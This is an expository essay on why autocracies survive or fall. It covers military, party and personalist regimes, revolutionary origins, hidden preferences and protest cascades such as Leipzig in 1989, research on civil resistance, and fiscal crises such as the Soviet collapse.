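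A faction that makes a convincing first move can therefore get the others to follow. In Spain in 1981, plotters seized parliament and expected the officer corps to accept the coup. Geddes thinks most officers would have done so if King Juan Carlos had not telephoned the senior commanders to say that he would resist. Officers who mainly wanted to be on the same side as their colleagues could then expect them to side with the king. A military president can lead an army out of government in the same way. The officers who follow usually keep their careers, and nervous new governments often raise their pay and budgets.

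Party officials have simpler wishes, because they want to hold office. Geddes gives their factions these payoffs.

| | Rival faction in office | Rival faction out of office |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's faction in office** | leader's 10, rival 8 | leader's 9, rival 3 |
| **Leader's faction out of office** | leader's 1, rival 5 | leader's 0, rival 0 |

If the leader shuts out the rival faction, its members still get a payoff of 3, because the party pursues policies they like and their connections remain useful. If the party loses power, they may hold a few seats in opposition, which is worth 5. They do best by sharing office, which gives them 8, and the leader's faction also does slightly better by including them.

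Geddes calls this a stag hunt, a game in which the hunters catch the stag only if they all stay, but her payoffs make the party more stable than that name implies. In a true stag hunt, a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too. In her version, each faction does better in office whatever the other does, so a rumour of departures that could break up a junta should have no effect on a politburo. During a struggle over the leadership, most officials wait to see who wins.

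*Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004) describes a strongman's regime in which the ruler's faction first decides how much of the spoils to share, and rivals among his followers then decide whether to support him or plot. Unlike a party leader, a strongman may gain by excluding people, because fewer people then divide the illicit income. He needs to leave the rivals only slightly more than they could expect from a plot. They usually accept, since they have no following of their own, the regime's corruption has compromised them, and they would lose their livelihood if he fell. Quarrels among his followers seldom bring the regime down, but it is vulnerable to anything that stops the payments or removes the ruler who makes them.

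### How long each type lasts, and how it leaves

Geddes tested the argument on 163 regimes that had lasted at least three years, leaving out monarchies. Among those that had ended by 1998, military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average, personalist regimes 15 and single-party regimes 23, not counting regimes that foreign troops or threats had kept in power. Half of all single-party regimes since 1946 were still in power, compared with 16% of personalist and 11% of military ones.

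Military regimes were most common in Latin America, which was richer than most regions with autocracies, so wealth or region might have explained the difference. In her 2004 analysis, Geddes controlled for wealth, region and economic growth. Military regimes still failed at 3.6 times the rate of personalist regimes, and single-party regimes failed at only a third of the personalist rate. In the later data, military and personalist regimes lasted a median of eight years, about a third as long as dominant-party regimes, which fits this pattern.

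Some juntas have nevertheless become entrenched. Officers governed Brazil from 1964 to 1985 and El Salvador from 1948 to 1984. Brazil's senior officers chose each president under agreed rules, while El Salvador's army picked a candidate and rigged the election so that its candidate always won. Both cases fit Geddes's account, because an accepted way of choosing the next president prevents one of the quarrels most likely to split an army.

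The types differ as much in how they end as in how long they last. Force ended most personalist and dominant-party regimes but fewer than half of military ones. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) puts the share of personalist regimes ended by force at over 90%. It reports that nearly 62% of military regimes gave way to democracy, compared with less than 45% of dominant-party regimes and 36% of personalist ones.

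Military rulers usually leave power by supervising an election among civilians, and they seldom run in it themselves. Military incumbents ran in 19% of the elections that ended their regimes, compared with 83% for dominant-party incumbents and 78% for personalist ones. This helps to explain military regimes' record of giving way to democracy, because a government with no candidate has less reason to harass the opposition.

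### What rulers can expect after losing office

Rulers also have to consider what will happen to them personally. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, 69% of personalist rulers went into exile, went to prison or were killed by their successors soon after losing office, compared with 37% of rulers in dominant-party regimes. The shares for military rulers and monarchs were in between.

A ruler's odds of escaping punishment also depend on what replaces the regime. Among dominant-party rulers, 36% escaped punishment when another autocracy followed and 80% when democracy did. For military rulers the share rose from 37% to 63%, and for personalist rulers from 16% to only 36%. A personalist ruler who accepts democracy therefore still has nearly a two-in-three chance of exile, prison or death. That gives him a good reason to hold on to power, and if he refuses to negotiate, his opponents have little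 choice but to use force.

These percentages do not measure how much safer a particular ruler would become by negotiating, because rulers who agreed to democracy may already have had fewer enemies or killed fewer people. But the pattern makes sense. Geddes points out that rulers lose most of their bargaining power when they leave office. Officers can still threaten a government that breaks its promise of an amnesty, and an old ruling party may still have voters. A strongman has usually weakened both the army and the party, so nobody is left to enforce the promise. Even an army's protection can fade. South Korea's officers negotiated from a strong position, but the country later punished its former military rulers more severely than most countries have.

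Geddes and colleagues conclude that an outsider might push a military or dominant-party regime towards democracy by cutting aid, but would probably have to offer a strongman safe exile as well. Few entrenched strongmen accept such an offer. Erica Frantz, who helped build the dataset, told Lyutova in *A very grim portrait* that personalist rulers who have lasted 20 years most often die in office, and that revolt is the next most common end to their rule.

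### The case for revolutionary origins

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, offer a rival explanation for the most durable party regimes, which is that they took power through social revolution. In a social revolution, as they define it, a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force, the old army collapses, and the new rulers set out to remake society. They find only 20 regimes with this origin among 355 autocracies since 1900.

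A revolutionary government makes enemies by seizing land, attacking religion or threatening its neighbours, and they often respond with civil war or invasion. Some of the new regimes fall, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia in 1979. The survivors come out of the war with a united leadership, a loyal army that the revolutionaries built themselves, and no rival organisation strong enough to lead an opposition. Levitsky and Way argue that these three strengths protect them against defections within the elite, coups and mass protest.

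Their example is the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin had purged the army's officers and ignored warnings of a German invasion, and the front was collapsing. When a few Politburo members came uninvited to his country house, he seems, by one account, to have expected them to arrest him. They did not, and the regime lasted another 50 years.

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, used data on all autocracies between 1900 and 2015 to test whether revolutionary regimes last longer. Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the rest 15, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020). Levitsky and Way, describing the same research, report that 71% of revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of others. The difference remained after the study controlled for wealth, growth, oil and whether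 a party, an army, a monarch or a strongman ruled, so regime type alone cannot explain it.

The 71% appears to leave out two revolutionary governments that fell within months, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919. Counting them would lower it to about 65%, still far above 19%. Of the 20 regimes, six fell within 12 years, and none of the other 14 fell before its twenty-fifth year. Twenty cases are too few to tell whether war strengthened the survivors, as the theory holds, or eliminated the weak regimes.

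Communist regimes are a useful comparison because their ruling parties had similar structures but different origins. Those in China, Cuba and Vietnam came from revolutions and survived the Soviet collapse, while those in Eastern Europe that depended on Soviet troops did not. But North Korea's communists, who took power under Soviet occupation and are not among the 20, also survived. Revolution cannot be the whole explanation, because long-lived ruling parties in countries such as Malaysia and Tanzania came to power without one. Revolution best explains the extreme cases, while Geddes's account of party careers applies to many more regimes.

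### How two of the oldest party regimes ended

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had both advantages, a revolutionary origin and an effective party, but it still suffered the kind of split that should be rare in such a regime. In 1987 Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former governor and the son of a president, left the party, and the next year ran against it. The PRI officially won, amid accusations of fraud, and governed for another 12 years.

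Like many ruling parties under pressure, Mexico's PRI kept control by letting the opposition compete a little more. By 1999 outside observers had certified the country's elections as free and fair, but Geddes did not yet count the regime as over, because nobody could know whether the PRI would accept defeat until it lost. It lost the presidency in 2000 to Vicente Fox, the candidate of an opposition party with a strong local organisation, and handed over power. The party survived the loss and won the presidency back in 2012.

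The Soviet Communist Party also opened a route to office that it did not control. Anderson's *By Whose Authority?* dates the start of the collapse to November 1988, when Estonia declared its sovereignty. The republics held competitive elections in 1990, which let ambitious officials build careers without the party. Boris Yeltsin, once the party's chief in Moscow, became Russia's elected president in June 1991. In Geddes's table, a rival faction's payoff is 8 for sharing power within the party and 5 for holding office after the party has fallen. If elections raise the payoff for holding office after the party's fall above 8, the rivals are better off without the party. A coup attempt by hard-liners failed in August 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

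In both countries, the leaders themselves changed the incentives that had kept officials loyal. A regime's type may explain why its officials stay together under one set of rules, but not why leaders change those rules.

### Whether the label explains the survival

A strong party may be a result of stability as well as a cause of it. Levitsky and Way note that Mexico's revolutionaries governed for 15 years before they created their party. Cuba's founded theirs six years after the revolution, and the party then did little for a decade. Other ruling parties did not protect their regimes, and those in Pakistan in 1958 and Ghana in 1966 fell at almost the first sign of trouble.

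Geddes and colleagues report that regimes whose military founders later created a party lasted three times as long as those whose military rulers had none. But a junta that falls in its second year has had little time to create a party, so some of this difference would appear even if parties did nothing to prolong a regime.

The rules for coding regimes can have a similar effect. If Geddes had counted a party regime as over once observers judged its elections fair, the share of single-party regimes surviving to 1998 would have been 33% instead of 50%. Single-party regimes would still have been the most durable of the three main types, but by a smaller margin.

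Many regimes also do not fit neatly into one type. Geddes and colleagues describe personalist and dominant-party rule as parts of a continuum that the coder has to divide somewhere. In Geddes's 2004 analysis, the most durable regimes were six in which party, army and ruler all mattered, which a theory of pure types does not predict.

Definitions of military rule vary even more. Cheibub and colleagues count any autocracy led by a current or former officer as military, which gives 1,737 country-years between 1946 and 2008. Geddes and colleagues also require that other officers be able to constrain the leader, which gives 575. Idi Amin's Uganda is military under the first definition and personalist under the second. The finding that military regimes tend to negotiate their exit from power applies only to regimes that meet the narrower definition.

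A regime can also change type while it is in power. Chile's junta chose Augusto Pinochet as its leader in 1973 partly because he seemed dull and respectful of rules. He stayed on active duty, controlled army promotions for 16 years and built an officer corps loyal to himself. Geddes and colleagues argue that a leader is more likely to take personal control where the army is already divided. Senior officers who cannot guarantee their subordinates' support have little to offer a ruler in return for a share of power, so the ruler builds up a civilian party or a personal following instead. A divided army may therefore both produce a strongman and make the regime fragile, in which case researchers would wrongly blame one-man rule for a weakness that existed before it.

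In the 1999 data, when a regime changed type, Geddes classified all of its years by the later period, which was usually the more stable one. Suppose that ten juntas each govern collectively for three years. Five then fall, and in the other five one officer takes control and rules until the regime falls in year 20. Under the 1999 method, five military regimes lasted three years each and five personalist regimes lasted 20, so the military regimes failed at a rate of 33% a year and the personalist ones at 5%. If we instead classify each year by who held power at the time, collective rule had five failures in 30 years, or 17% a year, and personalist rule had five in 85 years, or 6%. Juntas appear almost seven times as likely to fall as personalist regimes under the first method, and less than three times as likely under the second.

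Newer research avoids this problem by scoring personalism every year, using signs such as whether the ruler personally controls appointments and the security services. Researchers can then compare a regime before and after one person took control. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz also start with how united and disciplined the group that seized power was beforehand, because the regime's later survival can't have influenced that. Both approaches weaken the claim that a regime has a fixed type that determines how long it lasts. Geddes's reasoning about what officers and officials want largely still holds, but only for as long as the army or the party can constrain the ruler.

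This matters most for old party regimes, because a ruling party can keep its name and offices while losing control of its leader. Tunisia and Egypt both counted as dominant-party regimes or close to it, and had parties that reached into the bureaucracy and across the country. But Geddes and colleagues place both near the line between party and personal rule, because Ben Ali and Mubarak had taken over so many decisions. In 2011 both rulers lost power within weeks of the first mass protests, whereas the PRI had left through a negotiated election.

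## The view that mass uprisings bring autocracies down

Crowds protested against Ben Ali and Mubarak, and within weeks the officers and officials who had served each ruler stopped protecting him. Neither ruler had lost an election or a party vote. Scholars of mass protest think that counting such endings as coups obscures the role of the protests, because a general who removes a president might have stayed loyal without them.

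They argue that an autocracy depends each day on work its inner circle cannot do alone, such as collecting taxes, running trains, loading ships and guarding prisons. If most of the country stops obeying at once, the ruler can punish some people but cannot keep the country running. David Hume observed in the 1740s that governments rest on the opinion of the governed. In 1973 the American political theorist Gene Sharp catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action, including strikes, boycotts and refusal to cooperate with officials.

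Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, in an article summarised by Democracy Digest, call mass protest the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime today. They report that 60% of dictatorships faced at least one antigovernment protest between 2000 and 2017. That figure includes gatherings of only 50 people, most of which posed no threat to the regime. On this view, it is hard to explain why so few protests grow, and why those that do surprise almost everyone.

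### Why people hide what they think

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they show to others. People who dislike the government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. A regime that most people privately hate can therefore look popular, even to them.

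Suppose ten people want the government gone, but each will protest only after a certain number of others have started. Their thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 goes out alone, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all ten are in the street. If a second group is the same except that the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person goes out and nobody joins. Even a pollster who got honest answers from both groups would think them almost identical.

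The sociologist Mark Granovetter analyzed chains of this kind in the 1970s. They can also fail to start in a group that is much readier to act. If ten people each need just one companion, their thresholds average 1, compared with 4.5 in the first group, but nobody acts because none of them will go first.

Kuran explains where the thresholds come from. In choosing which side to take publicly, people weigh how others will treat them against the discomfort of saying what they do not believe. The more people take a side, the better its supporters are treated. People ignore the benefits of a new government, because one person's choice hardly affects whether they get one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking a side is worth 10 points times the share of society openly on that side, and that speaking one's mind is worth 8 points. If a share *S* already backs the opposition, a wholehearted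 opponent of the government gets 8 + 10*S* from joining and 10(1 − *S*) from staying loyal, so they join once *S* passes 10%. A lukewarm opponent, who gets 6 of the 8 points by joining and 2 by staying loyal, waits until *S* passes 30%. If the government doubles the 10(1 − *S*) reward for loyalty, those thresholds rise to 40% and 53%, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

This would explain some famous failures to predict revolutions. In Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would not live to see revolution in Russia. The CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. Even Khomeini, who was publicly predicting the monarchy's collapse, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. After a revolution, people have reason to reveal their old grievances, and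 historians can then use these to build a convincing story of why it had to happen. Kuran thinks revolutionary governments so often turn on people who risked their lives for the revolution because the new leaders have seen how quickly support can vanish.

The theory is much better at explaining why revolutions are surprising than at predicting them. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so the theory is as consistent with a country staying quiet as with a revolution. A fairer test is to follow one protest week by week.

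### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt, which the regime put down by force. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. On 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered with banners at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. Demonstrators marched on 13 consecutive Mondays from 25 September. The marches peaked on 6 November with more than 300,000 people, about 250 times the crowd at the church nine weeks earlier. The Berlin Wall fell three days later, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist.

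Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) studies five cycles of Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, 42 demonstrations in all. In an informational cascade, people change their minds after seeing what others have done. Kuran's protesters learn from a large crowd that it has become easier to join, whereas in Lohmann's theory they learn how many of their neighbours have had bad experiences of the regime, and therefore how bad it is. In her theory, a crowd has the most effect when it is larger than people expected and includes moderates, because committed opponents would have come anyway.

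Both accounts fit the growth of the crowds, but they have different implications for what happens next. If people had stayed at home only out of fear, the demonstrations could have remained large once the danger had passed. Instead they slowly died out, and Lohmann's explanation is that they had less and less left to reveal. Their decline is some evidence for the informational account, but it isn't decisive, because the demonstrators were also getting what they wanted.

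A small model in Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) helps explain why revolts are so hard to forecast. Ten people each value a new regime at 1, and a revolt succeeds if at least three of them join. Each privately knows how much they would lose by joining, from 0 to 1, and joins if that loss is smaller than the chance that their own participation will be decisive. If everyone correctly judges how likely the others are to join, three outcomes are possible: nobody joins and the revolt never succeeds; each person joins with a probability of 3.6% and it succeeds about once in 200 times; or each joins with a probability of 28% and it succeeds 57% of the time. The three cases differ only in what people expect of one another.

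Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990 and concluded in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995) that people joined the protests because they overestimated their own influence. Lohmann disputed this with a model in which people protest without making that mistake. Lohmann also objected that the respondents already knew they had won, which must have coloured their memory of how influential they had felt. Opp replied that surveys are better evidence of protesters' real attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. Opp may be right, but a survey taken a year after victory cannot settle what people believed before it.

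Opp, Voss and Gern's claim about organisation is better supported. They found that no group had organised the demonstration of 9 October, when thousands gathered and the authorities did not attempt a crackdown. According to an account that Dale discusses in *East Germany 1989*, the dissidents' civic groups remained marginal and did little to get others to protest. That fits well with a chain of individual decisions to join. But Leipzig does not establish that numbers alone were enough, because the Soviet Union had decided not to intervene, and people who came to realise this had less reason to be afraid.

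### What the campaign data add

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They define a campaign as sustained action with recognisable leaders and a political goal, almost always to end a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They counted it as a success if it had a discernible effect and achieved its stated goal within two years of ending. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

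*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, this time counting only successes within a year of a campaign's peak. Nonviolent campaigns also tend to win sooner, according to a study led by Ilker Kalin, described in Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026).

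Stephan and Chenoweth explain the difference mainly by participation. Far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla band, and a large, varied movement is more likely to include people the regime's supporters know or depend on. Officials can change sides without expecting the opposition to kill them. If the regime shoots unarmed people, more of its own supporters may turn against it. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners publicly backed the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, professional associations and unions stopped cooperating with Omar al-Bashir's government.

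The statistics support only part of this explanation. Where regimes responded with violence, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. But Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolent methods to make such defections more likely, and they found no significant effect. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the rest, they suggest, civil servants or other civilians may have shifted their loyalty, as many did in Eastern Europe in 1989. If they are right, a ruler can fall after losing the cooperation of other groups, even if most of the security forces stay loyal.

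These success rates don't measure how often uprisings end autocracies, because the campaigns include struggles against foreign occupation and for secession, and some challenged democracies. Removing a ruler may also leave the regime in place. Chenoweth lists Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, among the rulers whom protesters toppled in 2019, but one of his former prime ministers succeeded him.

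### The 3.5% claim

The best-known claim from this research is that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population at a peak event. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.75 million people. Chenoweth, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), calls it a tendency rather than a law. In Bahrain, a movement that began in 2011 failed decisively even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

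Chenoweth also warns against treating the number as a target. In a passage that the Commons Library quotes, Chenoweth says that the people in the streets are usually only a small part of a movement's support, and that wider public support is much harder to measure. Another reason for caution, suggested by threshold models, is that a crowd can be large because the regime is already failing. In the group of ten, the last person joins only after the other nine, so a turnout of ten means that each person's joining has already prompted the next. An organiser who brought out the same number by other means, without persuading anyone beyond the movement's existing supporters, should not expect the same result.

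### Missing failures and easy targets

Datasets of uprisings rarely include movements that the police break up in the first week. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their data might lean towards successful nonviolent campaigns for this reason, and asked experts to name failures they had missed. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq later identified 13 omitted campaigns in South America. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reports that 11 of them were nonviolent and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the data had missed some cases but replied that Lehoucq might have used different criteria.

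Missing failures probably don't explain the whole gap. Lowering the success rate from 53% to 26% would require about 104 unrecorded failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the data. The data also omit small failed insurgencies, because the main source for violent campaigns included only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

The evidence is much weaker when researchers try to isolate the effect of nonviolence from other factors. Dworschak re-ran the eight main statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which has the same title as their article. Three models that used all 323 campaigns showed a clear advantage for nonviolence. Two models that controlled for the most factors had complete data for only 134 campaigns, and the advantage they showed was uncertain. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign could overturn the book's main finding. Some models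 also held the number of participants constant. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, controlling for participation removes much of the effect being measured, so a weak result from these models is weaker evidence against the theory.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) found that the book had misreported some results in favour of its thesis, and that reasonable changes to the models removed nonviolence's advantage. The paper adds that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they responded with a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, whose title describes the evidence for nonviolent resistance as "surprisingly strong".

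Even complete data would not solve the problem that movements choose their methods. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of success against a weak regime and a 20% chance against a strong one, whether or not it uses violence. If 80% of nonviolent campaigns but only 15% of violent ones face weak regimes, they will succeed 52% and 26% of the time. Those are almost exactly the observed rates, even though the choice of method makes no difference in this example. Chenoweth answers that the advantage of nonviolence remains after controlling for regime type, repression and military capacity. These controls are sensible, but activists may know things about a government's weakness that are not in any dataset. Some movements also take up arms because peaceful protest has failed, as in Syria after 2011, and a researcher who then counts the campaign as violent attributes the failure of peaceful protest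 to violence.

So while nonviolent campaigns have won more often than armed ones, it is less certain that nonviolence was the reason. That uncertainty matters more to an activist choosing a strategy than to an account of how autocracies end. Unarmed movements have helped bring down entrenched regimes, including East Germany's, whether or not armed ones would have done as well in the same places.

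### Why uprisings have been failing more often

Chenoweth reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s to about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34%, while the rate for violent campaigns has fallen to 8%. These figures run to 2019 and are the latest available, because Chenoweth has not yet released the data through 2021. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell as they became more common. At least 96 began between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the previous decade, itself a record.

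Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements:

- They have become smaller. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010.
- They rely too much on demonstrations. A march on a Saturday need not disrupt anything the ruler depends on, whereas a general strike does. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) adds that leadership and training have sometimes mattered more to a movement's success than money.
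- They organise online, which brings out crowds quickly but does less to build organisations that can plan and negotiate. It also makes surveillance easier.
- More than half now have a violent fringe, up from about a third between the 1970s and 2010, and this gives governments an excuse for repression.

The other explanation is that governments have become better at resisting uprisings. They have watched earlier ones succeed and learned to take new ones seriously, infiltrate them and divide them. Chenoweth accepts that this may have happened but is sceptical of the related claim that today's regimes are more entrenched. Observers called Bashir's government entrenched until it fell, then decided that it had been weak all along. Chenoweth also doubts that the United States' retreat from promoting democracy explains much, because American support for democracy was never consistent.

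More brutal repression is only part of the answer. Peace Science Digest, summarising earlier work by Chenoweth, reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. But mass killings of nonviolent protesters became less frequent in the same period.

Chenoweth's list is a persuasive description, but governments may have caused some of the items on it. Agents who infiltrate a movement often try to provoke violence, so a violent fringe can grow because policing has improved. Armed campaigns have also become less successful, and neither marches nor social media explain that. Those campaigns had other troubles, including the loss of superpower sponsors after the Cold War, but we would expect both kinds of campaign to succeed less often if states had become harder to overthrow.

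Part of the decline may also come from better reporting. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn of events that once went unreported. If researchers now hear of small, unsuccessful movements that they would have missed in 1985, the recorded average size and success rate will both fall even if the movements themselves haven't changed. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. A drop from 65% to below 34% seems too big to be explained by reporting alone, and Chenoweth has more recently concluded, on the website of the Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, that "authoritarianism is winning".

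### Elections as a moment to act together

Hidden preferences also help explain why uprisings so often follow elections. A secret ballot lets people across the country oppose the government on the same day without saying so in public. If the government then announces a result that few people believe, everyone has the same grievance at once, and each can guess that others are angry too. Protests over disputed elections brought down governments in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. In Algeria, Bouteflika set off protests before the vote by seeking a fifth term.

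Most autocracies hold elections. Carl Henrik Knutsen, Håvard Mokleiv Nygård and Tore Wig argue in *Autocratic Elections* (2017) that these elections endanger rulers in the short term but make them safer later. A vote gives opponents a date and a cause to organise around. Over the years, though, regular elections help the ruling party learn where it is unpopular and which local bosses can deliver votes, and allow it to offer ambitious opponents seats they will want to keep.

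Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime without elections has a 5% chance of falling each year. A similar regime holds elections every five years, and its risk is 8% in the election year and 3% in each of the others. The first has a 77% chance of surviving five years and the second has an 81% chance, even though the second is more likely to fall in an election year than the first is in any year.

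The short-run danger is easier to test than the long-run benefit, because researchers can compare the same regime just before and just after a vote. The long-run benefit is harder to separate from selection, since a ruler who is already secure takes less risk by holding elections. Rulers can also misjudge how secure they are, because voters have been hiding their views from the government too.

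## The view that autocracies fall when the money runs out

Some scholars think a fall in revenue is the most dangerous thing that can happen to an autocracy, because it weakens the support of generals, officials and ordinary voters at once. These groups have different reasons for tolerating an autocrat, but most of them get something from the same state budget. Before an election, ruling parties in autocracies commonly raise public wages, hire more staff and hold down the price of food or fuel. They often do the same when they fear a strike or a coup.

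### What a ruler can do with less money

A ruler whose revenue falls can spend reserves, borrow, create money, raise taxes or cut payments. Suppose a state takes in 100 a year, spends all of it and has reserves of 30. If revenue drops to 85, the ruler can keep paying everyone in full for two years. After that, if foreign lenders refuse, the ruler has to leave someone worse off. Creating money keeps wages the same on paper, but it raises prices or, where the government fixes prices, causes shortages.

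A smaller budget does not automatically give the inner circle a reason to rebel. In the earlier example, allies received 6 for staying loyal, while a coup worth 20 if it succeeded had a 25% chance of success, so attempting it was worth 5. If revenue falls by a quarter and the ruler cuts the allies' share to match, loyalty is worth 4.5 and they rebel. But whoever takes power would also inherit the lower revenue. If the value of holding power also falls by a quarter, to 15, attempting a coup is worth 3.75 and the allies stay loyal. A crisis is therefore most dangerous to a ruler when allies blame the ruler for it or expect the money to return under someone else.

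Rulers can also protect the people they need most when money runs short. Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021. The country went through years of hyperinflation and millions of people left, but Nicolás Maduro's government stayed in power. It gave senior military officers control of food imports, mines and state companies, while teachers and nurses earned a few dollars a month.

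### How the Soviet government ran out of money

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was the world's largest oil producer. It exported oil and gas for hard currency, which foreign sellers would accept, and spent much of it on grain because its own farms did not grow enough. In 1986 the world oil price roughly halved after Saudi Arabia raised its output. Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's first post-Soviet reforms, estimated the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year and traced the Soviet Union's collapse to the Saudi decision.

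The government also lost revenue through its own decisions. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which began in 1985, cut one of the state's largest sources of tax revenue. From 1988 a new law let state enterprises keep more of their earnings, and many used the money to raise wages. The budget deficit grew from about 2% of national output in 1985 to about 9% in 1988, and the government covered much of it by creating money. As a result, most Soviet workers still received their wages but could find less and less to buy.

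In July 1989 coal miners in Siberia went on strike over shortages of soap and other goods, and the strike spread to other coalfields. The government promised them better pay and more goods, which it could provide only by creating more money and borrowing more abroad. When miners struck again in the spring of 1991, they demanded Gorbachev's resignation.

The shortages also set officials against one another. Regional authorities kept food they were supposed to deliver elsewhere. After the 1990 elections, Russia and other republics withheld much of the tax revenue they owed the central budget. The political scientist Steven Solnick compared the officials' behaviour to a bank run, in which each person who sees others taking assets has a reason to take some before nothing is left. By late November 1991 the central government could not pay its own staff without help from Yeltsin's Russia, and a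 month later it ceased to exist.

The oil price can't explain all of this. Other oil exporters suffered the same shock and kept their regimes. Cuba's regime survived even though its economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993, after it lost its Soviet subsidies. Soviet republics could withhold taxes partly because Gorbachev had let them elect governments with their own authority. But the lack of money helps explain why he could not buy back their cooperation and why the end came so quickly.

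### Whether crises bring autocracies down

In *Democracy and Development* (2000), Adam Przeworski and three co-authors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues reply that the evidence shows only that crises had not made democratisation more likely, because Przeworski's team measured continuous spells of dictatorship rather than individual regimes.

A study that counts only democratisation could easily miss a large effect. Suppose that among 100 autocracies in a normal year, two become democracies and three fall to new autocrats, while among 100 in crisis, two become democracies and eight fall to new autocrats. The crisis has doubled the failure rate from 5% to 10%, but the study would record a rate of 2% in both groups.

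Djuve, Knutsen and Wig found that regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries and after weak growth, both since 1946 and in the full record since 1789. Weak growth was associated with more coups and uprisings, while low income was clearly linked only to uprisings. In their 2018 working paper, a country twice as rich as another had roughly 37% lower odds of losing its regime to an uprising.

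However, the estimated effect of growth is modest. If a regime has a 5% chance of breaking down in a normal year and growth falls from 3% to −7%, the working paper's estimates for the period since 1946 would put its risk at about 7.5%. The estimates for the whole period since 1789 would put it at just under 6%. Even in such a year, the regime would have a better than 90% chance of surviving. These estimates cover democracies as well as autocracies, so they do not settle the argument with Przeworski.

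The link between growth and regime survival may also hold only in certain periods. Djuve (2021), in *Regime Transitions Revisited*, reports that growth seems to have protected regimes only in the two long eras when breakdowns were frequent, from the 1790s to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995. But in the working paper, the estimated effect of growth was about as large in the calmer eras. That estimate was less certain, as one would expect when few regimes fell.

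In *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, Krishnarajan (2018) reviews the literature and finds studies almost evenly split on whether economic crises destabilise autocracies. Many autocrats have outlasted severe slumps, including Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire (1975–1983), Augusto Pinochet in Chile (1982–1983) and Paul Biya in Cameroon (1987–1994). Krishnarajan explains the mixed results by dividing the path from crisis to breakdown into steps, and the process can stop at any of them. People first become unhappy about the economy, then blame the regime, then challenge it through protest, rebellion or a coup attempt, and finally the regime either resists or falls.

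Krishnarajan finds that long slumps and high inflation have stronger effects than sudden shocks, sovereign debt crises, currency crises and banking crises. This is what we would expect if rulers can use reserves and loans to get through a bad year but not a bad decade. High inflation is also hard to hide, because it cuts the value of every soldier's and official's pay. Competitive elections held during a crisis raise the risk of a coup attempt for some time afterwards. In autocracies, Krishnarajan traces this to the increased repression that follows.

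Political trouble can also cause an economic crisis, for example when investors flee a country where they expect a coup. Krishnarajan therefore isolates the part of each country's crisis that comes from changes in the world economy, which one unstable country is unlikely to have caused. The method is imperfect because a world slump may also hurt a ruler in other ways, such as by leading foreign patrons to cut aid. The test for autocracies also counts irregular removals of leaders, which many regimes survive.

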